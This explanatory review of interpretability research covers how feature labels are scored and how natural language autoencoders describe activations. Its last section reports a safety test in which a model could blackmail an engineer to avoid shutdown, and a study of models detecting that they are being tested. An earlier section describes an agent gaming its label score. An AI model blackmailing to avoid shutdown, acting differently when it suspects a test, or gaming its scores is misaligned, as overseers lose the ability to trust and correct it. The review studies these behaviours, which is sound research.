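So researchers have a good reason to oversample firings. They can still estimate precision with little work by separately sampling texts that match the label. Of 50 random excerpts containing "stop", only about ten would activate the feature, which is enough to reject the label. Matching texts are easy to find when the label names a word, but much harder to find when it names something like irony.

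### Narrow labels and idle clauses

Scoring doesn't expose a label as too narrow when the test excerpts all share the label's accidental detail. If the five strongest excerpts all contain "don't stop", the label "'stop' after 'don't'" gets a perfect top-and-random score despite missing a quarter of all firings. If five excerpts were drawn at random from the 200, there would be about a 24% chance that none contained "won't stop". With 50 excerpts, that would almost never happen, so detection with excerpts from the whole range of activations is good at exposing this fault.

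Simulation-based scoring can't detect an unnecessary detail in a label if every excerpt in the corpus shares that detail. For example, if the excerpts for both the explainer and the scorer come from song lyrics, the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't' in song lyrics" would have perfect precision and recall, even if the feature fires just as readily in emails. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only describe a correlation.

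Simulation-based scoring can miss extra clauses even more easily. A label affects the score only through the scorer's predictions, so two labels that lead to the same predictions on every test text get the same score. Suppose somebody adds "in pleas to a person who is about to give up" to the correct "stop" label. The clause won't lower the score if every activating excerpt in the test happens to be such a plea. Even if some aren't, the score may not drop, because a scorer might go by the words "don't stop" and ignore the rest. And if the clause were "which the model uses to predict encouragement", no test of this kind could check it, because it doesn't describe when the feature fires.

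*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes a feature that fires on the word "papers" in each of its three strongest excerpts. Its 34-word label explains that "papers" often refers to written documents, such as academic papers or court documents, and frequently comes up in connection with writing, research and education. These are general facts about the English word. The strongest excerpt is about abrasive papers, which aren't documents, and another is about the papers a driver carries. A scorer could get all three excerpts right from the word "papers" alone, so the other 33 words, some of them misleading, probably wouldn't lower the score.

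Gao and colleagues used an improved version of the Neuron to Graph method that mostly avoids this problem, because it tests each word before including it in the pattern. It starts from a text that activates a feature and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces the remaining words one at a time with a blank, and if the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. From "please don't stop", for example, it would remove "please" but keep "don't", because the feature doesn't fire without "don't".

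The patterns also take little compute to check against a corpus, so researchers can measure both precision and recall. But they can express only sequences of words, and many features can't be described that way. Of two patterns that Gao and colleagues publish, one has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the other has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

### Harder tests and stricter wording

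The usual remedy for broad labels is to include hard negatives, texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find them by searching for sentences similar to the activating ones. They report that labels tend to be too broad and don't account for features with several meanings, and that close negatives expose biases in existing methods.

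In the "stop" example, a test might use five activating excerpts and five non-activating ones with phrases like "bus stop" or "stop it". The label "stop" would predict ten firings and get five right, which is no better than guessing, while the correct label would get all ten right. The broad label's precision is 0.5 on this test, compared with 0.2 in the corpus, because the tester chose the proportion of activating excerpts. Hard negatives are therefore good for comparing labels but don't show how often a label will be wrong in ordinary text.

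Hard negatives also do not expose a label that is too narrow. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" correctly excludes every "bus stop", and its score drops only if the test includes an activating excerpt such as "won't stop". A test that combined only the strongest excerpts with hard negatives would penalise labels that are too broad but miss those that are too specific, so it also needs varied activating excerpts.

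EleutherAI looked for hard negatives another way, by using texts that activate features with similar directions. But similar features often fire together, so some of these texts may also activate the original feature. EleutherAI hadn't fully solved this problem and put the results in an appendix.

Another test has a model write texts from the label and checks whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this with ten texts for each of 300 labels and found that a significant fraction of the labels didn't produce activating texts. The test can catch broad labels, because a writer who knows only the label "stop" may well write about bus stops. But it can miss a label that is too narrow, since every text written from "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests of this kind favour labels that are too specific, which is the opposite of simulation's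 bias, so it makes sense to use the two together.

When a label's wording is ambiguous, the score also partly reflects how the scorer interprets it. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and ask whether it covers question marks. If it does, a neuron that ignores question marks counts against the label; otherwise, the neuron supports it. More than 30% of the labels that Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to". "Pizza and related food items" could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both.

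Several researchers have responded by giving labels a stricter form. Ma and colleagues write them as separate components and refine them over several rounds, and report that both changes improve the labels. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) find free-text labels often vague and inconsistent, and in *Semantic Regexes* they replace them with a structured language for describing features. Huang and colleagues propose going further and using something like a programming language. Researchers could at least remove a component and test it separately, which is difficult with a clause in a sentence. But readers would have to learn the notation, which would weaken the main attraction of labels, that anyone can read them.

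Hard cases matter most for labels that name something abstract. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines features that seem connected with reasoning because they respond differently to texts with and without it. The researchers altered texts that strongly activated such a feature and produced reasoning texts that suppressed it. They conclude that these features may track simpler things that tend to accompany reasoning. It would be hard to show this difference with a detection test that uses random negatives, since most random web text contains neither.

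### Prediction and causal effect

A label can predict a neuron's firing perfectly without showing what the firing does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods, which might make the model capitalize the next word or help it count sentences. The label "periods" gets the same score in either case.

Bills and colleagues did propose a score that involves the model's output. They replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, and measure how much this changes the model's predictions of the next token:

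$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[D(m_{\text{simulated}},\, m)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[D(m_{\text{mean}},\, m)\big]}$$

Here m is the model's normal output, and D measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The denominator is the change in output when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A score of 1 means the simulated activations are as good as the real ones, and 0 means they are no better than the average.

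This score is an improvement because it gives more weight to the places where the neuron affects the output, but it still tests only whether the label predicts activations. The label "periods" could score 1 whatever effect the neuron has on the output, and so could "periods, used for counting sentences", even if the model never counts sentences. The method also took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation.

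Huang and colleagues tested prediction and causal effect separately. For the prediction test, they randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that each label covers and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for words that made the neuron fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the sentences manually, found over 95% valid, and excluded the rest.

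These labels were among the top 0.6% by simulation score, yet on average more than a third of the firings they predicted didn't happen (precision 0.64), and they missed half of the firings that did (recall 0.50). A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labeled "color-related words" fired on "violet" but not on "magenta".

Part of the gap comes from how Huang and colleagues defined firing. They counted any activation above zero, while simulation scores depend mostly on the strongest activations, so a label could describe those well and still have low recall here. They also found a correlation of −0.1 between simulation score and F1, but only among labels that had already scored at least 0.8. This suggests that labels scoring 0.95 are no better than those scoring 0.85, but leaves open whether labels scoring 0.8 are better than those scoring 0.2.

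The causal test involves swapping activations between two prompts. In the researchers' example, a neuron supposedly represents years. They record its activation while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", then insert that value while the model reads "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron does represent the year, the model should now answer 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on tasks such as converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities. They grouped neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept and swapped larger and larger shares of each group, starting with the highest-scoring labels. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons. The labels did better than chance only for numbers.

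Choosing neurons by directly measuring which ones fire on the relevant words and not on others was far more effective than choosing them by label or at random. So some neurons did matter for these tasks, but using the labels to decide which ones to edit was little better than picking at random.

The problem may lie partly with neurons, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. We therefore can't assume the result applies to sparse-autoencoder features, which did better than random features on Paulo and colleagues' intervention test. For both neurons and features, a high score for predicting when they fire is no evidence for a claim about their effects.

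### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether scores would fall if the model had learned nothing to explain. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters, which were either untrained or scrambled after training. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

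For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise at every token as a control, so that no word had a consistent representation, scores fell almost to chance. For the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer models.

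This is probably because even a random network treats the same word similarly each time. An autoencoder can therefore find features that fire on one particular word, and these are the easiest to label. The "papers" feature comes from an untrained model.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if the features become more abstract, but not in the random models. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different words and still fitted their labels, and the average score did not show this difference.

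Labels can be correct despite these results. A feature in the random network does fire on "papers", and a label that says so is accurate. But some labels claim much more. One feature in a scrambled model fires on the token "Stark" in all three of its published excerpts, which mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. Its label describes nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. The explainer received more than three excerpts, so it may have had some reason for this label, but it still attributed an abstract idea to a network that couldn't have learned one.

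*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are restricted to random values. The ordinary ones scored 0.90 for interpretability and the restricted ones 0.87. On artificial data with known features, the autoencoders recovered 9% of the true features, although they explained 71% of the variance.

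Random controls are a good test of a score. If the score can't distinguish a trained model from a scrambled one, researchers shouldn't cite it as evidence of what the trained model has learned.

### What a high score licenses

When Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, the average F1 was 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. So a high score is good evidence that a label is related to its neuron and will help predict strong firings in similar text. If the test also includes weak activations and hard negatives, a high score is evidence for the label's boundaries too, at least where those texts tested them.

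Scores are most reliable for comparing two labels for the same feature, using the same scorer and the same fresh excerpts. If a longer label scores clearly higher, its extra words help predict when the feature fires. If the two labels score the same, the test doesn't support the extra words, though it doesn't show that they are false.

Comparisons between features are less reliable, because a low score can have several causes. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that the usual procedure makes it hard to separate the quality of the label from that of the feature. The paper proposes measuring interpretability without writing labels, and compares the results with human judgements. Zhang and Wang add that a score also depends on the texts, the explainer, the scorer, and how fine-grained a concept the researchers are looking for. The same score may therefore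 mean quite different things in different pipelines.

Average scores for a whole dictionary have a further problem, which is that they usually count every feature equally. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They then average this over inputs and check separately how interpretable the more and less dominant features are. In the dictionaries they studied, which had 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some dictionaries over 30%. Ten features are at most 0.25% of a dictionary, so the average score would hardly change if all ten had worthless labels.

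## Can a label be too short or too simple?

Most of the examples so far have favoured short labels. "Forever" fitted its feature better than three adjectives about eternity, and "papers" could have replaced 34 words about documents. But a feature may fire only under certain conditions, or on several related phrases, and a label needs extra words to record that. The best argument against brevity is that the usual tests don't show what a short label leaves out. Random non-activating texts rarely expose a missing condition, so a label without conditions can score higher simply because it is easier to apply.

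### Experts against the pipeline

In an audit, Parkhamchuk and Payne found fault with 19 of Delphi's 50 labels. They then tested whether people or an agent could do better by comparing Delphi's labels for 27 features with labels from their own agent and from human interpretability researchers. The human researchers could try prompts on Neuronpedia and steer the model, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. They wrote their labels to meet the audit's criteria.

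| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

Guessing would score about 50% on each test. The experts did little better than that on detection and fuzzing, but almost matched the others on embedding. In embedding scoring, a small model turns the label and each test text into a list of numbers, and the label scores well if its numbers are closer to those of the activating texts. This checks whether the label and the texts are about similar things, without requiring a scorer to apply the label as a rule.

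One feature fires on the phrase "so far". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label scored 59%. It also covered "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature.

The expert's label almost certainly scored 59% because the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to apply it. Suppose half of the test texts activate the feature. Delphi's score then means that the scorer recognised at least 95% of the activating texts from "so far" alone. The expert's label also covers those texts, so a scorer that applied it literally would do at least as well on them. The total could then fall to 59% only if more than three-quarters of the non-activating texts contained "thus far" or "to date", and neither phrase is that common.

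But the same arithmetic also supports Delphi's label. At most 5% of the activating texts can have lacked "so far", unless the scorer also accepted "thus far" as a match. The expert's additions may well be true, but they concern a small share of the firings, and many readers could do without them.

### Why the experts scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that careful labels contain qualifications that confuse the scorer. The "so far" example and the embedding scores both fit this explanation, as does the fact that human labels don't always score badly. Paulo and colleagues tested human labels for 100 features and found a median detection score of 0.74, the same as for labels by Llama 3.1 70B. On simulation the human labels scored best, at 0.36 against 0.29. The experts' labels therefore probably scored low more because of how they were written than because humans wrote them. EleutherAI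 had noted in 2024 that people don't always write labels with detection and fuzzing in mind.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that many features can't be described cleanly in one sentence, which would limit the score of any label. They grouped the features by how much of the total activation came from the most common token. The best label for each feature averaged 91.6% where that token supplied at least half of the activation, and 76.7% where it supplied less than a tenth.

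The experts trailed the best labels by 21.6 points on the cleanest features and by 17.2 on the most diffuse. If messy features were the cause, the experts should have come closest on the clean ones. This is a rough check, because each group has only five features. Messiness is still a reasonable explanation of why some features are harder than others, but it doesn't explain the experts' results.

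Some features may also have a clear description that nobody has found yet. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents refined their labels by running experiments on new texts. The refined labels predicted the activations of hard-to-interpret features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods did. One feature that had looked opaque turned out to fire on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism.

Finally, the experts' labels may really have been worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider them better, but they judge the labels by the criteria the experts were trying to meet and report no independent test. One expert's label, which described a feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, well below guessing, although it held up in manual testing. The expert knew what "nonstandard" meant, but another reader might apply it quite differently. Simple labels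 can have the same problem. For another feature, "function words in narrative text" scored 39%.

An expert found that one feature anticipates words about applications, but the expert's label scored only 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the feature's inputs. Detection can't test a claim about a feature's output, so the lower score is not evidence against the expert's label.

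The 58% average therefore combines several kinds of failure, so we can't read it as a measure of the experts' accuracy. A fairer test would give the scorer one clause of a label at a time and count a text as a match if any of the alternatives fits. The "so far" label would probably do much better on this test, but the "nonstandard" label probably wouldn't.

### Chasing the score

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could score its own labels as it worked. For the feature with the "nonstandard" label, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times to try to gain 2%, without investigating further. On a test with 200 texts, 2% is four more correct answers, and the best of 45 attempts could easily gain that many by luck.

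As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because labels in that style scored higher. The agent rarely steered the model, since evidence about outputs didn't improve its score. In several runs it found a correct label and then changed it to a worse one. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

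These are good reasons to distrust a simple label chosen only for its score. But the pressure didn't always lead to simple labels. When the agent was wrong, its labels tended to be too specific, whereas Delphi's labels were vague and roughly correct.

Other researchers report that refinement improves labels by adding missing conditions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that revises a first label up to four times and ranks all the versions on seven measures. In one case, the first label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised versions corrected a serious omission by adding that the text is informal French.

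Their overall figures are less convincing. Four of the five candidates were revisions, so a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. A revision came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the explainer, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and only 64% with GPT-4o mini, where the original label won almost twice as often as it would by chance. These win rates are no evidence that revision generally helps, and for GPT-4o mini they suggest that a typical revision was worse than the original.

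*SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) gives a clearer example of a condition that belongs in a label. Neuronpedia's label for a feature in the model Qwen3-4B covers English negative contractions with "n't". The SAGE agent tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and concluded that the feature responds to "can't". The narrower label is well supported because the agent tested the broader one and it failed. The agent's wording is still poor, because it adds remarks about punctuation, line breaks and "occasional spillover" when "the ending of 'can't'" would have been enough.

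Han and colleagues compared their agent's labels with Neuronpedia's on 12 layers across three models, using ten features from each. When a model wrote texts from the labels to activate the features, the average success was 0.59 for the agent's labels and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's. When a model used the labels to predict activations on held-out texts, the averages were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.64. The first test favours narrow labels, so some of the larger gain may come from narrowness alone.

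### One label for 101 features

Short labels can also be true without distinguishing one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, calls this problem descriptive collision. Of the paper's 722 hand-labelled features, 82.1% share a label with at least one other, and the largest group is 101 features labelled "plural nouns".

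McCann defines a set of labels' resolution as the amount of information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to:

$$R = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here N is the number of features, and nₐ is the number that have label a. The first term is the information needed to pick out one feature, 9.50 bits for 722 features. The sum is the average information still missing after someone reads the label, 2.85 bits. The labels supply the other 6.65 bits, or 70% of the total, and leave a reader as uncertain as if they were choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 missing bits.

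Some of the information missing from the labels is in the notes that annotators attached to 70 features. Of these notes, 39 contain hedges such as "mainly" or "except". For features labeled "plural nouns", the notes mention algebra, scientific writing and several languages. A reader who sees only the two-word label misses these distinctions.

The problem is probably smaller in a typical dictionary than these figures suggest, though. The 15 most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, so the annotated features cover a narrow range of subjects. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 locations in the two models, so knowing a feature's location narrows the candidates to about six on average. As McCann acknowledges, some features in different layers may have the same function, in which case they should share a label.

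McCann expects collisions to be at least as common among machine-written labels, but hasn't measured them. They may well be rarer by this definition, because resolution treats two labels as the same only if their wording is identical. Two 30-word labels will seldom match exactly, even if they mean the same thing, so verbosity could hide the problem.

### Rewarding labels for being different

Numbering the labels from "plural nouns 1" to "plural nouns 101" would increase their resolution without adding any information about what the features respond to. The same weakness affects a cheap correction that McCann proposes, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it:

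$$S_{\text{adj}} = \frac{S_{\text{det}}}{n_a}$$

Suppose the label "plural nouns" has a detection score of 0.90 for one feature, which becomes 0.009 when divided by 101. If the explainer adds "in formal writing" without any evidence, and no other feature has that longer label, the divisor becomes 1. Even if the false restriction lowers the detection score to 0.60, the adjusted score is also 0.60, so the correction rates the overclaiming label about 67 times as high as the original.

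A perfect label that two features share gets an adjusted score of 0.50. When Paulo and colleagues paired features with random labels, the median detection score was 0.51, so a random label that no other feature has would typically score higher than the perfect shared one.

McCann's other proposal, the discrimination score, is much harder to fool. For a feature f, it starts by choosing k other features that fire on many of the same texts. For each of these neighbours g, it samples pairs of texts: t⁺, on which f fires but g doesn't, and t⁻, on which g fires but f doesn't. A judge model reads f's label, e, and estimates the probability J that f fires on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives t⁺ the higher probability:

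$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big[J(t^+, e) > J(t^-, e)\big]$$

If f fires on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in biology, the label "plural nouns" fits both kinds of text, so the judge will be right about half the time. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. "Plural nouns in formal writing" would score only slightly higher than "plural nouns", because algebra and biology texts are both fairly formal. An unsupported detail helps only if it happens to separate the two features' texts.

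EleutherAI's earlier tests with neighbouring features had trouble with texts that activate both features, and the discrimination score excludes those texts. But McCann has proposed this score without running it at scale. With the suggested eight neighbours and four pairs for each, every label would need 32 comparisons. The score could also miss a false detail that fits both features' texts equally well, as "in formal writing" does here.

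### Labels that activate their feature

*SAEExplainer* provides some of the strongest evidence for narrower labels. It trains a model to label features directly from their directions. The model proposes six labels for each feature, and another model writes four texts from each label. Training then favours the label whose texts activate the feature most strongly.

For the Dart feature, the trained model's label names the language and several of its components. A text written from this label reached an activation of 135.5, compared with the maximum of 80.6 that Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature. For the feature previously labeled "third-person singular verbs", the trained model described film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text written from that label reached 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum. Texts written from the old labels activated neither feature.

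The researchers tested 300 features in each of six layers, two from each of three models. For each label, they measured the share of ten new texts that brought the feature above half of its recorded maximum activation. The six-layer averages were 49% for the trained model's labels, 27% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 43% for Neuronpedia labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trained model's labels scored highest on every layer, but switching to Sonnet 4.5, a stronger explainer, achieved about three-quarters of their average gain over the default labels.

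Human readers also did better with the trained model's labels. Three annotators each used labels for 50 features to choose between a text that strongly activates the feature and a similar one that doesn't. They were right for an average of 43.7 features with the trained model's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with the default labels. Guessing would give 25. This is a good test because a label that is too broad would fit both texts.

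The trained labels were also more distinct. Among the pairs of features with the most different directions, 15.9% had default labels that ranked in the 10% most similar, compared with 3.7% for the trained labels. If labels were unrelated to directions, the figure would be about 10%, so the default labels made these features look more alike than chance would. Unlike resolution, this measure compares the labels' meanings, so numbering the labels wouldn't improve the score much, but adding an invented detail still might.

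None of these tests is good at showing that a label is too narrow. The text written from the Dart label mentions the language's core library, a class called Zone, and two programming terms, so we can't tell from its high activation which of them mattered. The "Hates" label adds that the titles have provocative or humorous themes, and the test text lists three such titles, so it can't show whether the feature also fires on a gloomy title, or on "she hates Mondays" in ordinary conversation.

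The training also rewards strong activation without penalising missed firings. When the researchers selected from ten candidates per feature instead of two during training, texts written from the labels activated the features more reliably, but the labels described the features' effects on output less well. They attribute this to a preference for strongly activating labels, which narrows the labels' meaning.

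### Length, specificity and support

Length, specificity and support are different properties of a label. Length is the number of words, a label is more specific the fewer texts it fits, and support is how well the evidence rules out the alternatives. "Nouns that refer to more than one thing" is longer than "plural nouns" but no more specific. "Plural nouns in recipes" is more specific, but the evidence for "plural nouns" doesn't support it. The label "can't" became better supported, with no change in wording, when Han and colleagues' agent found that "won't" didn't activate its feature.

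Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to account for length in future scores. A simple penalty on length would favour Neuronpedia's 11-word label about web development over the trained model's 30-word label about Dart, even though only text generated from the longer label activated the feature. "Code in the Dart programming language" is shorter than either, keeps the restriction that mattered most, and drops the details that nobody tested separately.

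## How much of a paragraph-length activation explanation is true?

An explanation's broad claims about a text are more reliable than its specific ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations of activations in Claude Opus 4.6, the source texts supported 64% of claims about themes but only 24% of claims about details. These figures don't cover claims about what the model was thinking, because a source text can't confirm or refute those. Researchers have still used explanations to find real faults, but explanations didn't help a strong model that could already read the transcript predict ordinary behaviour.

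### From an activation to a paragraph and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their method a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer turns one activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation.

The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to write four or five snippets describing a vector. Software replaces the numbers that normally represent the placeholder with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a few hundred tokens without receiving the text that the target was processing.

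The reconstructor receives only the explanation. It has the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, plus a learned map that converts its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. Training minimises the error of this guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is an explanation that the verbalizer V writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation:

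$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

At an FVE of 0.7, for example, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give.

Without further training, a copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, because it was never trained on such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads a passage that breaks off at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

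Claude's lists are guesses about another model's processing, based only on the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The prompt also tells Claude to be specific and invites it to include examples from the passage. Claude can quote accurately because it has the passage, but the verbalizer learns to include the same kind of specifics and quotes when it has only an activation.

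Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation and earns more reward for those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor trains on the same explanations. The reward is the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error, less a penalty for leaving the initial style:

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V \,\Vert\, V_{\text{start}}\big)$$

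The D term measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved since the warm start, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the penalty keeps explanations fluent. Claude also still writes short paragraphs with bold headings after training.

The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The reward does not depend on whether claims are true, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

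### A couplet about a carrot

One published example begins with the words "A rhyming couplet", followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and a line break. Opus 4.6 finishes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA describes the activation at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Its explanation runs to five paragraphs and includes these claims:

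| Claim in the explanation | How it compares with the prompt |
|---|---|
| The text is a short, playful verse | The prompt announces a couplet, and the line about the carrot is fairly playful. |
| It contains the line "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it" | This is close to the real line, but it is a misquotation. |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | The prompt has no such header. |
| It contains "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" | Nothing in the prompt resembles this. |
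| The verse is probably about a rabbit | The prompt doesn't mention a rabbit, but the model's next line ends with one. |

A reviewer who deleted every detail that isn't in the prompt would remove the header and the white jacket, but also the rabbit. The claim about the rabbit is the most valuable one in the explanation because it concerns what the model is about to do. The rabbit is also easy to guess, since few words both rhyme with "grab it" and relate to carrots.

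### Accuracy falls with specificity

To measure how often explanations are wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text like that used to train language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims from each explanation, sorted them by specificity and judged whether the text supported them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea | 64% |
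| Entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

Most of the fall comes between themes and entities, so an explanation becomes much less reliable as soon as it names something.

Haiku sometimes miscategorises claims, but random mistakes would make the gap between themes and details look smaller than it is. If Haiku misjudged 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, the real figures would be about 68% for themes and 18% for details.

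At these rates, an explanation with one theme, one entity and three details would average fewer than two true claims out of five. If errors were independent, all five claims would be true in about one explanation in 400. Errors probably aren't independent, but wholly accurate paragraphs must still be rare.

False claims are usually related to the text. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the NLA's explanation referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text didn't mention. The *Sillok* is the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, so a reader who knows Korean history might find this error more convincing than a random one.

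Agreement with other methods doesn't confirm an explanation's details either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that sparse-autoencoder features generally support the explanations, but that the explanations are often more specific than the broad concepts these features capture. A feature for Korean history would support an explanation's theme but wouldn't test its mention of the *Sillok*.

Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims in the final explanation had also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This may be partly because claims about themes both recur more and are more accurate. Neighbouring activations also share most of their context, so agreement among ten explanations is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

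Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the reconstructor could be used to identify false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. But the results for single texts were noisy, and the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims. Deleting a claim could also have little effect because another sentence in the explanation carries the same information.

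### Claims about the model's thinking

All of these checks compare an explanation with the input text, but the explanation is supposed to describe an activation. The model may have been predicting that the *Sillok* would come up next, in which case a claim that is false about the text would reflect something real in the activation. A claim can also be true of the text without coming from the activation. The verbalizer is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it can make inferences beyond what the activation contains. If an activation encodes only "Korea" and "sixteenth century", the verbalizer could still name a king and sometimes be right.

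The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to claims about what a model is thinking. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the target model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It chose not to, and its written reasoning didn't mention any suspicion that it was being tested. An explanation of one of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Readers can't tell from the transcript whether that is accurate.

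Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested such claims in bulk, using prompts that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. They took explanations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in any explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 26% for problems from a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, although several differences were within the noise.

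These comparisons also change the text, so an explanation could mention a benchmark just because the prompt looks like one. One published example that counts as aware, "Consistent with swebench task format", describes the task and doesn't obviously express a belief. The steering test is stronger evidence. In all six evaluations the researchers sampled, the rate of awareness rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it.

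The rates mean little on their own. With 50 explanations per transcript, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

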